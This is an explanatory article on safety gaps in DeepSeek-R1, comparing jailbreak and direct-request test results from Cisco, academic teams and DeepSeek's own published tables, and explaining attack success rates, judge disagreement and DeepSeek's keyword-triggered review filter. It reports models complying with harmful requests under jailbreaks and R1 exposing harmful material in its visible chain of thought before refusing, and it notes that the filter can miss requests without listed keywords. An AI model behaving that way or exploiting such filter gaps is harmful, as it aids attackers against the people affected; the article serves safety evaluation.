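# Safety gaps in DeepSeek-R1 and other fast-follower reasoning models

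## What is DeepSeek-R1, and what counts as a safety gap?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download. According to IBM's explainer *DeepSeek*, the company grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016. R1 scored close to o1 on tests of mathematics, programming and science, four months after OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had announced o1. Outside testers soon found that R1 would help with harmful requests that the most cautious Western models refused, and people have since argued about how much DeepSeek's speed in catching up contributed to this.

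### o1, R1 and the distance between them

Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained by their developers to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how they differ from other models with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" immediately and then justified it. A reasoning model went through the clues, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Writing out these steps takes extra computing time at every use. The gains are clearest in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured science questions, where someone can check each step.

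OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, the company's ordinary chat model. OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's chain of thought but hid the raw text. It wanted to monitor that text for signs of manipulation, which works only if the model hasn't been trained to make the text look good, and it also cited competitive advantage. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1 shows users the whole chain, as did a preview version that *Reasoning Revealed* found roughly comparable to o1-preview on several benchmarks. Dangerous detail can appear in a visible chain even if the final answer leaves it out.

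DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the full release of R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of less than a tenth of a question on a fifteen-question exam. o1 scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, by 75.7% to 71.5%. The widest difference was on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where o1 scored 47.0% and R1 scored 30.1%. DeepSeek's release notice (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", which seems fair for mathematics and competition programming but rather generous for factual recall.

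DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China. The two columns therefore come from different laboratories' test set-ups, and a one-point difference means little. The models may also have memorised old exam questions, which circulate on the web and end up in training data. DeepSeek checked for this with the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% and o1 80%, so their scores remain close on new questions.

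The capability lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching it. For DeepSeek-R1, it was a little over four months counting from OpenAI's September announcement, or about five weeks counting from the December version in DeepSeek's table. Both models are old now, and OpenAI has deprecated o1.

### Fast followers, distillation and open weights

A fast follower is a developer that reproduces a leader's capability within months, often by using published methods or the leader's own outputs. Training on those outputs is called distillation. The developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. This is cheap, and Bengio and colleagues cite work that fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs a teacher that is already there,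 but it can spread abilities quickly, even from closed models.

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that the web pages in the base model's training data contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI models, but that DeepSeek did not include them on purpose. On this account, DeepSeek distilled o1 at most indirectly. DeepSeek attributes R1's gains in reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

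Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which it made by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Their names all contain "DeepSeek-R1-Distill", and IBM warns that they are fundamentally different from R1. A safety test of one of these models is a test of a Qwen or Llama model with some extra training, and R1 may behave differently.

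R1 has open weights, which means DeepSeek published all 671 billion of its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. (Full open source would also include the training data and code.) Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy of R1 and alter it, whereas o1 runs only on servers that OpenAI or its partners control. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, and expressly allowed others to sell what they built with R1 and to train their own models on its outputs. DeepSeek also rented out access to R1, at a price VentureBeat put at $2.19 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, compared with $60 for o1.

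R1's lag behind the best closed models was short even for an open model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at "only several months".

### How testers count a jailbreak

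The simplest safety test is a direct request, in which the tester asks plainly for something harmful and sees whether the model refuses. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the user wants the harmful output. An AI agent is a model that can browse, run code or send messages on a user's behalf. In agent hijacking, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in a page or document that the agent will read.

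The usual measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{requests for which the attack worked}}{\text{requests tried}}$$

If a tester tries 50 harmful requests and the attack gets a compliant answer to 10 of them, the rate is 20%.

That looks simple enough, but there are two places where it gets slippery. One is the number of attempts. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper behind a widely used public set of 400 harmful behaviours, gives the formal version for one behaviour *y*:

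$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the *N* attack prompts, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer to one of them, and *c* is a judge that returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. This formula gives the share of prompts that succeed. Security researchers at the networking company Cisco, who tested R1 soon after its release, instead measured the share of behaviours for which they found any jailbreak. Suppose an attack gets five tries at each of the 50 behaviours, and exactly one of the five works each time. The success rate is then 20% by prompt (50 out of 250) but 100% by behaviour (50 out of 50). Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a patient attacker would experience. Persistence helps against even the best-defended models. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found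 that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past their safeguards about half the time.

Results also depend on the judge, usually another model rather than a person, that decides whether an answer was harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers that test models in this way and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then had eight common judges mark the same 1,040 answers from two small Llama models. The share marked harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older Llama as more vulnerable and another rated the newer one as more vulnerable, while a human marker saw little difference between them. The judges disagreed partly because it is debatable whether, for example, an obviously absurd fake news story does any harm. They also made errors, and one tool flagged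 refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs.

The numbers still have some value. When Wan and colleagues compared a weak attack with a strong one, all eight judges scored the strong one higher, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge can easily explain a difference of a few points between two studies, but it is much harder to explain a fifty-point difference that way within a single study that uses the same requests, attack and judge for every model.

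### Three meanings of "safety gap"

People who say that R1 had a safety gap can mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

"Safety gap" may refer to weak model-level safeguards, meaning the refusal behavior that a developer trains into the weights. DeepSeek did some of this training with R1. Every downloaded copy includes these safeguards until someone removes them.

Or they may mean that there is no service-level filter, which is a separate check that the model's host runs on prompts and answers. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes DeepSeek's own filter, which the company calls its "risk control system". After each turn of a conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, the system sends the message and R1's reply to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks the reply against eleven safety standards. The system then uses the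 result to decide whether to retract the exchange. Messages that match no keyword skip this review. People who download R1 don't get the filter and have to build their own if they want one.

The risk control system can make a large difference. DeepSeek combined its own harmful test questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and had a version of GPT-4o judge the answers. Without the system, as in the downloadable model, 85.9% of R1's answers were unsafe, the worst result in the comparison. With it, as on DeepSeek's website, 4.3% were unsafe, which was among the best results and better than o1's 12.1%. The system achieved this largely by refusing to answer, which it did in 87.3% of responses.

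This also complicates comparisons with closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes how companies such as OpenAI combine trained refusals, automatic classifiers and enforcement of their usage rules. An outsider sees only the combined result, so a test of R1's bare weights against o1 compares a model with a whole system. That comparison is reasonable for someone deciding what to install on their own server, since they will get the bare weights. It is weaker evidence of which laboratory trained its model more carefully.

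In the remaining sense, a safety gap is a lack of evidence. The developer either did not test the model for dangerous behaviour before release, or tested it and published nothing. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. Developers customarily publish such results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI issued one for o1-preview and reported in the accompanying announcement that the model gave safe answers to 93.4% of a set of difficult prompts, including jailbreaks, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. Even OpenAI's published evidence is incomplete. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested a version of o1 before its December release, but OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) omitted their results. The outside experts OpenAI hired to attack the model worked on a near-final version rather than the released one, though OpenAI judged the later changes too small to matter.

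DeepSeek's safety comparison for R1 came too late for anyone who downloaded the model in January 2025, since it uses leaderboard scores that the company looked up that April.

A developer can do well on one of these counts and badly on another because it decides them at different times and for different reasons. It has to build in refusals during training, where they compete with its other goals for the model. It can add a filter in the week of the launch. It can publish its results or withhold them, whatever they show. A laboratory with a well-behaved model may publish nothing, and DeepSeek eventually published the 85.9% figure itself.

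Political censorship is a separate issue. R1 could refuse too little, by giving out instructions for a weapon, and also refuse too much, at least from the point of view of a reader outside China, by declining to discuss Chinese politics. DeepSeek's list of safety standards partly separates the two, with compliance with "Local Policies" as one item and advice on illegal activities as another. But the same filter enforces both, so a count of how often DeepSeek's website refuses to answer would mix them together.

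## How did R1 do in the first outside jailbreak tests?

The test that put R1's safety in the news was published on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the model's release. It was run by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. They picked 50 of HarmBench's 400 harmful behaviours at random, ran an automated jailbreaking program against each, and got R1 to comply with all 50. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had "failed every single test". One of the academic teams testing R1 at about the same time got unsafe answers to only 12% of its requests.

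### Fifty out of fifty

Cisco put the cost of the assessment at under $50, or at most a dollar per behaviour. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely next word, so anyone repeating the test should get much the same answers. Software sorted refusals from compliance, and people checked the jailbreaks. Cisco's post does not give the number of tries per behaviour, so the jailbreaks of R1 may have worked on the first attempt or only after many.

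The researchers ran the same test on five other models. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists them and gives the range of their scores. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, at 26%, and the other four ranged from 36% to 96%. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Futurism reports 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o scored 86%. The 64% figure for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is less certain because it comes from HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, which gives a different score for Claude than the other outlets do.

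Most coverage compared R1's 100% with o1-preview's 26%. R1's result looks much less unusual next to 96% and 86%, as readers pointed out in the comments under Cisco's post.

Fifty prompts is a small sample, so it's worth working out how much these rates could have moved by luck. Call R1's true rate over all behaviours of this kind *p*. The chance of 50 successes in 50 is then *p*⁵⁰. The usual 95% interval leaves out any *p* so low that a result this extreme would turn up less than 2.5% of the time:

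$$p^{50} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93$$

So R1's true rate lies somewhere between about 93% and 100%. The same method gives these intervals for the others:

| Model | Behaviours jailbroken, of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
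| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

R1 is clearly worse than o1-preview and Claude, but these results don't distinguish it from Llama. If R1 and Llama faced the same 50 behaviours, as Cisco's description implies, they differed on only two, both in Llama's favour. With two equally weak models, both differences would favour Llama one time in four. R1 and GPT-4o differed on seven behaviours, all in GPT-4o's favour. The chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 128, so R1 was probably somewhat weaker than GPT-4o against this attack.

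These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from randomly sampling 50 behaviours, not the choice of attack or any filters that OpenAI and the other hosts may have been running in front of their models.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". However, the test did not isolate the effect of those methods, and Meta's model did about as badly without them.

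### Asking plainly

A jailbreak that works on almost every model is not very useful for comparing them. Direct requests show the differences better, and R1 looks worse on these.

For *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović, Patel and colleagues sent R1 and three other models 200 HarmBench requests with no jailbreak. Llama-Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, flagged 30% of R1's answers as harmful, compared with 13.5% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5%, or one answer, for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The Llama and Gemma models each have less than a fiftieth of R1's parameters, so a model doesn't need to be large to refuse such requests.

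R1 gave harmful answers to 58.8% of the misinformation requests, 46.4% of those about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and 42.5% of those about cybercrime. It did so for only 5.3% of the harassment requests, so it had evidently learned to refuse some things. The percentages imply that the chemical and biological category held just 28 requests, so the true rate there could be anything from under 30% to over 60%.

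*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set, AIR-Bench, whose 5,694 prompts are based on risk categories in government regulations and company policies. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the request. By that strict standard, 48% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and 30% for o3-mini, the small reasoning model OpenAI released at the end of January 2025.

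The difference was far wider on computer crime. Zhou and colleagues asked for help with 377 known cyberattack techniques, and R1 gave at least some help with 93% of them, compared with 19% for o3-mini. They also told each model to run a phishing conversation with a simulated victim. R1 went along in all 200 conversations and o3-mini in 5%. The other open-weight models in the study did almost as badly as R1, and even the best of them, Llama 3.3, went along in 96%.

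Zhou and colleagues tested whether o3-mini refuses everything that sounds alarming by giving it 250 harmless questions worded to sound dangerous. o3-mini fully answered 92.8% of them, compared with 96% for R1, so its caution only slightly reduced how often it answered harmless questions.

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025), by a team in Spain, reports a much lower rate of unsafe answers. The team used its own tool to generate 1,260 unsafe requests, three for each combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. These fall somewhere between direct requests and jailbreaks, since some used role-play or appeals to authority. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers then read every answer it had marked as unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from DeepSeek's model (12%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%).

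Two features of the test design complicate this tenfold difference. Arrieta and colleagues could not fit the full R1 on their hardware, so they tested the 70-billion-parameter distilled version, which is based on Llama. They had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme, and OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the 1,260 requests as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. The researchers counted all of these as safe, so the o3-mini result also reflects the service's filtering.

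Most of the gap probably comes from the model and some of it from the filter. Of the 695 requests that got through the filter, o3-mini answered 15 (2.2%) unsafely. To match DeepSeek's total, it would have needed to give unsafe answers to another 136 (24%) of the 565 rejected requests. These were presumably the most blatant requests, so we can't rule that out from the numbers alone, but a model that fails on 2% of the subtler requests seems unlikely to fail on a quarter of the obvious ones.

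Arrieta and colleagues also found that R1's failures were mostly clear-cut and often gave more detail than the request called for. Many of o3-mini's 15 failures were borderline, and the researchers had to argue about them.

### Jailbreaks on larger samples

Two of these teams went on to try jailbreaks, and R1's disadvantage against other open models disappeared. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 itself write the attacks and tried them on the same four models:

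| Model | Direct request | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 73.0% |

With 200 requests, each jailbreak figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so R1, Llama and Gemma are statistically tied. Gemma was excellent at refusing direct requests, but its refusal rate collapsed when a jailbreak was used. Whether R1 is less safe than Gemma therefore depends on which users are the concern. The direct-request rate is the better guide to what a casual or impulsive user will get, while the jailbreak rate is more relevant to a determined attacker, who will look for a jailbreak.

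Zhou and colleagues ran 810 ready-made jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 74% of the time on R1, 82% on Llama 3.3 and 85% on DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. R1 was the most resistant of the open models they tested. The prompts succeeded less often on o3-mini, at 57%, and the 17-point gap is well outside the margin of error for a sample this size. But o3-mini is hardly secure if more than half of the prompts worked on it.

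These rates classify each answer as safe or unsafe but don't measure how useful an unsafe answer would be. Zhou and colleagues took the AIR-Bench questions that R1 and V3 had both answered unsafely and had two other models score the answers for helpfulness. R1's answers scored higher. In the phishing conversations, R1 also rated 2.9 out of 5 for skill at manipulating the victim, compared with 2.2 for V3 and 1.6 for Llama 3.3. Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore enable quite different amounts of harm, and the better reasoner is likely to enable more.

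The rates also cover only R1's final answers, although users can read the whole chain of thought. When Zhou and colleagues judged answers and chains of thought separately on jailbreak prompts, 33% of the answers were safe but only 19% of the chains were. In some cases R1 worked through the harmful material in its chain of thought, flagged the problem at the end, and then refused in its answer, leaving the material visible directly above the refusal.

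### The same model in Chinese

DeepSeek built R1 for Chinese and English speakers, and two Chinese teams tested whether it refused unsafe requests consistently in both languages. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test cases based on the Chinese government's security standard for generative AI and ran them on the full R1 in both languages. When asked directly, R1 gave unsafe answers to between 15% and 28% of requests in Chinese and between 54% and 69% in English, depending on the category.

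Across the four categories that Ying and colleagues scored, R1's rate of unsafe answers averaged 22% in Chinese and 62% in English. V3 showed almost no such difference, at 9% and 13%. Testing R1 only in Chinese would have made it look much safer. One category is violation of "core socialist values", where an "unsafe" answer may be political speech that a reader outside China would want the model to give. But politics does not account for the gap between languages, which was just as wide for commercial misconduct (28% in Chinese against 69% in English) and for infringement of people's rights (20% against 66%).

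Under jailbreaks, the gap between languages narrowed again, with R1 giving unsafe answers roughly 80–90% of the time in Chinese and 85–95% in English. V3 did worse, reaching 95–100% in many categories. Some other Chinese models did far better. Ying and colleagues found that Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 1.9% under the same jailbreaks, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the direct requests in Chinese. Alibaba's reasoning model, QwQ-32B, did slightly worse than R1 on those direct requests, at 26.6%. So some of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors were able to build stronger refusals at the time, at least into their ordinary chat models.

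The second team works for China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested R1 only in Chinese, with questions based on the same government standard. R1 refused 67.6% of the risky questions, ten percentage points fewer than the best model in the comparison, an older Qwen. It answered about a third of them, but its harm rate was 0%, meaning the evaluators judged none of those answers harmful.

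That zero is hard to trust. Zhang and colleagues' examples of bad answers include one in which R1 suggested ways to bring about age discrimination through workplace culture. If that answer did not count as harmful, the threshold for harm was high. R1 also did poorly on a multiple-choice test of recognising risky content, getting 71% correct compared with 91% for the best model. Some questions were political, such as whether posting evidence that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines amounts to inciting secession.

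### Security vendors and a rival's remark

Several companies that sell AI security also reported on R1 in these weeks. Zhang and colleagues summarise a report by Enkrypt AI, which simulated attacks on R1 and described it as highly biased and prone to producing insecure code, hate speech, threats, and material on self-harm and crime. Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs reached similar conclusions.

Enkrypt AI followed its findings with a "safety-aligned" version of R1. In its post, Cisco told businesses to use third-party guardrails and mentioned that its method resembled the one in its product AI Defense. Cisco also part-funded the study by Zhou and colleagues, and two of its researchers are co-authors. Companies that sell safety products have a reason to publicise safety failures. This probably affected which comparison went into the headline, but it doesn't make the results wrong. University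 teams without an obvious product to sell also found R1 easy to jailbreak.

The most alarming claim came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor that makes Claude. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. In a podcast interview dated 5 February, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might become so later that year or the next.

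Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model he meant, how many questions Anthropic asked, or how other models scored. Anthropic (2025) wrote to the White House science office on 6 March. According to The Decoder, its submission named R1 and said that the model gave out such information even to users who expressed harmful intent. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee in written testimony that DeepSeek's systems had the same risks as American ones "but without the interventions". In a follow-up question to Clark, Representative Haley Stevens described the finding as "minimal refusal", which is a weaker claim than no blocks at all.

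The closest public check on Amodei's remark is the chemical and biological category in the test by Marjanović and colleagues, where Llama-Guard flagged a little under half of R1's answers. That result points the same way as his remark but is less extreme. The two tests may not conflict, since HarmBench's requests are public and Anthropic was looking for rarer information, which R1 may not have recognised as dangerous. Amodei also had reasons to stress the point, as he was competing with DeepSeek and used the same interview to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. His remark is best treated as informed testimony that nobody outside Anthropic can yet compare with the other results.

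### Why the rates differ so widely

| Test | Model | Requests | Judge | R1 unsafe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrieta and colleagues | 70B distilled | 1,260, varied styles | GPT-3.5, then people | 12% | o3-mini 1.2% |
| Ying and colleagues, Chinese | Full R1 | Direct | GPT-4o and Qwen, people on a sample | 15–28% | V3 5–14% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Full R1 | 200 direct | Llama-Guard | 30% | Gemma 2 0.5% |
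| Zhou and colleagues | Full R1 | 5,694 direct | GPT-4o | 48% | o3-mini 30% |
| Ying and colleagues, English | Full R1 | Direct | GPT-4o and Qwen, people on a sample | 54–69% | V3 9–21% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Full R1 | 810 jailbreaks | GPT-4o | 74% | o3-mini 57% |
| Cisco | Full R1 | 50 behaviours, any jailbreak counts | Software, then people | 100% | o1-preview 26% |

Like R1's rate, o3-mini's varies widely in the same table, from 1.2% to 57%, so most of the variation must come from the tests.

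Jailbreaks account for much of the variation in R1's rate of harmful responses. When Marjanović and colleagues added a jailbreak but kept the models and the judge the same, R1's rate rose by 42.5 points. In Ying and colleagues' tests with direct requests, the rate was about 40 points higher in English than in Chinese.

The number of attempts can explain the rest of the climb to 100%. Zhou and colleagues counted each jailbreak prompt separately and got 74%. Suppose an attacker with that success rate may try three times on each behaviour, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success is

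$$1 - (1 - 0.74)^3 \approx 0.98$$

Some behaviours are harder to unlock than others, so real attempts are not independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, the same model could easily produce both results, 74% by prompt and 100% by behaviour.

The low 12% figure more likely reflects the requests and the judge than the use of a distilled model. Zhou and colleagues tested the distilled 70B version alongside the full R1 and found it slightly less safe on AIR-Bench (54% unsafe against 48%) and about equal under jailbreaks. It was safer on the cyberattack requests, but only by 15 points. Many of the requests behind the 12% figure touched on current events and could get a harmless reply. Arrieta and colleagues also rechecked the answers that the judge, GPT-3.5, had labeled unsafe but not the 1,096 it had labeled safe, so any harmful answers it missed were not counted.

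The choice of judge or question set can by itself change a result a lot. Ying and colleagues and the China Unicom team both put direct questions to the full R1 in Chinese, based on the same government standard, and got 22% and 0%. HarmBench results also depend on which part of the benchmark a tester uses. DeepSeek later reported that R1 without its filter had a safety score of only 35% on HarmBench, which would mean about 65% unsafe, and noted that R1 did badly on questions about intellectual property. Marjanović and colleagues used six categories that leave out copyright, which may partly explain their figure of 30%.

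Every study that included an OpenAI reasoning model found R1 or its distilled version less safe than the OpenAI model, by 11 to 95 points. R1's rank among open models depended on the test. It was far less safe than Gemma on direct requests, about as safe as Gemma under jailbreaks, and slightly safer than Llama 3.3 on Zhou and colleagues' 810 prompts.

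## What safety testing did DeepSeek publish?

The outside teams that tested R1 in early 2025 had no safety figures from DeepSeek to compare with their own. DeepSeek first published some on 17 September 2025, almost eight months after releasing the model, in the supplement to a paper in Nature. The supplement's tables are detailed, and some are less favorable to R1 than most of the outside tests were. DeepSeek's commentary is more favorable than the tables, and parts of it don't match the numbers.

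### What a reader could learn in January

The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, released with the model, has sections on method, experiments and discussion but none on safety. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists 19 tests whose results DeepSeek published at release, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. None measures whether R1 refuses harmful requests.

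DeepSeek wrote that a final round of reinforcement learning was meant to make R1 more helpful and more harmless. The only effect of the safety training that it quantified was a lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. R1 scored 63.7%, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed this mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after safety training, and wrote that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training. As of January, DeepSeek had not published how many harmful requests the training led R1 to refuse.

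OpenAI had published a system card for o1 the month before. It reported how o1 handled harmful requests and jailbreaks, and rated how much o1 could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's written policy on testing for dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, dated from December 2023. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that a later version asks for tests of only a small minority of AI risks and lets the chief executive decide whether OpenAI runs them at all. Still, people deciding whether to rely on o1 could read and dispute its test results.

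### The peer reviewers' questions

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in September, is a revised version of the January paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. By then people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models.

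DeepSeek gives no date for its tests of R1. It compiled the comparisons with other models after the release, but it may have had some of the R1 figures earlier. It had done some safety work before the release. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek used a separate model to score R1's answers for safety during training. DeepSeek had trained that model on 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled safe or unsafe.

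### How the filter works

The safety report first describes the risk control system, which filters conversations on DeepSeek's own website and app. When a user's message contains a listed keyword, the system has DeepSeek-V3 review the exchange and uses the result to decide whether to retract the exchange. Under the review prompt in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, V3 must first analyse R1's reply, then list the number of each of the eleven safety standards that the reply breaks, or −1 if it breaks none.

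One of the eleven standards warns V3 about jailbreaks and instructs it to fail any unsafe reply, even one with a disclaimer. Another covers advice on illegal activities and groups weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking with gambling. Much of the rest is about running a public chat service. V3 is supposed to flag earthquake predictions, lottery tips, invented bank card numbers, promises to phone the user, and instructions for getting around network restrictions.

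If a harmful request contains none of the listed keywords, the reply goes unreviewed. DeepSeek writes that it chose V3 as the reviewer to balance effectiveness with efficiency. The keyword step presumably saves money too, since V3 would otherwise have to read every conversation on the site.

The filter checks an exchange after R1 has replied, and the word "retracted" suggests that a user may see a reply before it disappears.

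DeepSeek recommends that other companies hosting R1 build a similar filter, since downloaded copies come without one. It published the full review prompt but not the keyword list, so another host can copy V3's review step but has to work out for itself which conversations to send for review.

### R1 on DeepSeek's own questions

For its main test, DeepSeek divided unsafe content into 28 subcategories, such as terrorism, privacy violations and academic ethics. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labeled each answer "unsafe" if it broke ethical or safety standards, "safe" if it engaged with the question and warned the user about the risks, or "rejection" if it only refused. DeepSeek ranks a rejection between the other two because it gives the user no information. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o's labels matched those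 of human markers more than 95% of the time.

DeepSeek then randomly attached its 2,232 jailbreak templates to the questions and ran the test again. The table gives the percentage of answers in each group except the safe one.

| Model | Unsafe, direct | Refused, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
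| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, bare | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, bare | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

Without its filter, R1 has the highest unsafe rate in both tests. Its rate is more than 55 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's under jailbreaks, but only about three points higher on direct requests, a difference that could be chance with 1,120 questions.

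The refusal rates suggest why. When DeepSeek added the jailbreak templates, refusal rates rose by 18 to 40 percentage points for the four models from other companies. Those models, or filters around them, treated the templates as suspicious. Bare R1 refused less often, and V3's rate hardly changed.

The filter removed 95% of R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks (the unsafe rate fell from 85.9% to 4.3%) but only about two thirds of them on direct requests (25.2% to 8.5%). My best guess is that stock jailbreaks stand out because they're likely to contain listed keywords and the review prompt instructs V3 to look for them. A harmful question in everyday words is probably easier to miss. If so, the 4.3% reflects how well the filter handles familiar templates, and a new kind of attack might get through more often.

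DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with V3 also differs from the outside tests. DeepSeek found R1 worse than V3 under jailbreaks by almost 50 points. Marjanović and colleagues found R1 worse by only 6.5 points, while Zhou and colleagues and Ying and colleagues both found V3 worse. R1's chain of thought may explain some of the discrepancy. V3 doesn't write one, so if GPT-4o read R1's chain as well as its answer, R1 had more text that could be judged unsafe. DeepSeek doesn't specify what GPT-4o read in this test. But when Zhou and colleagues judged R1's chains separately, they found only 19% of them safe, which is not far from DeepSeek's result.

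### Bare models and whole systems

DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever filters those companies ran, so the fair comparison with o1 is R1 with its filter. In that comparison, R1 did better than o1 under jailbreaks and about the same on direct requests.

The natural comparison for R1 without its filter is V3 without its filter, since DeepSeek built both on the same base model. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 72B is probably another. DeepSeek concludes that open models like its own and Qwen are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than closed ones because local copies have no filter. Its table gives this little support. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbreak prompts, slightly fewer than the closed model GPT-4o. If DeepSeek ran Qwen without a filter, as its explanation implies, an open model could resist jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o with trained refusals alone. R1's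 85.9% rate of unsafe answers would then be due to R1 itself rather than to its being an open model.

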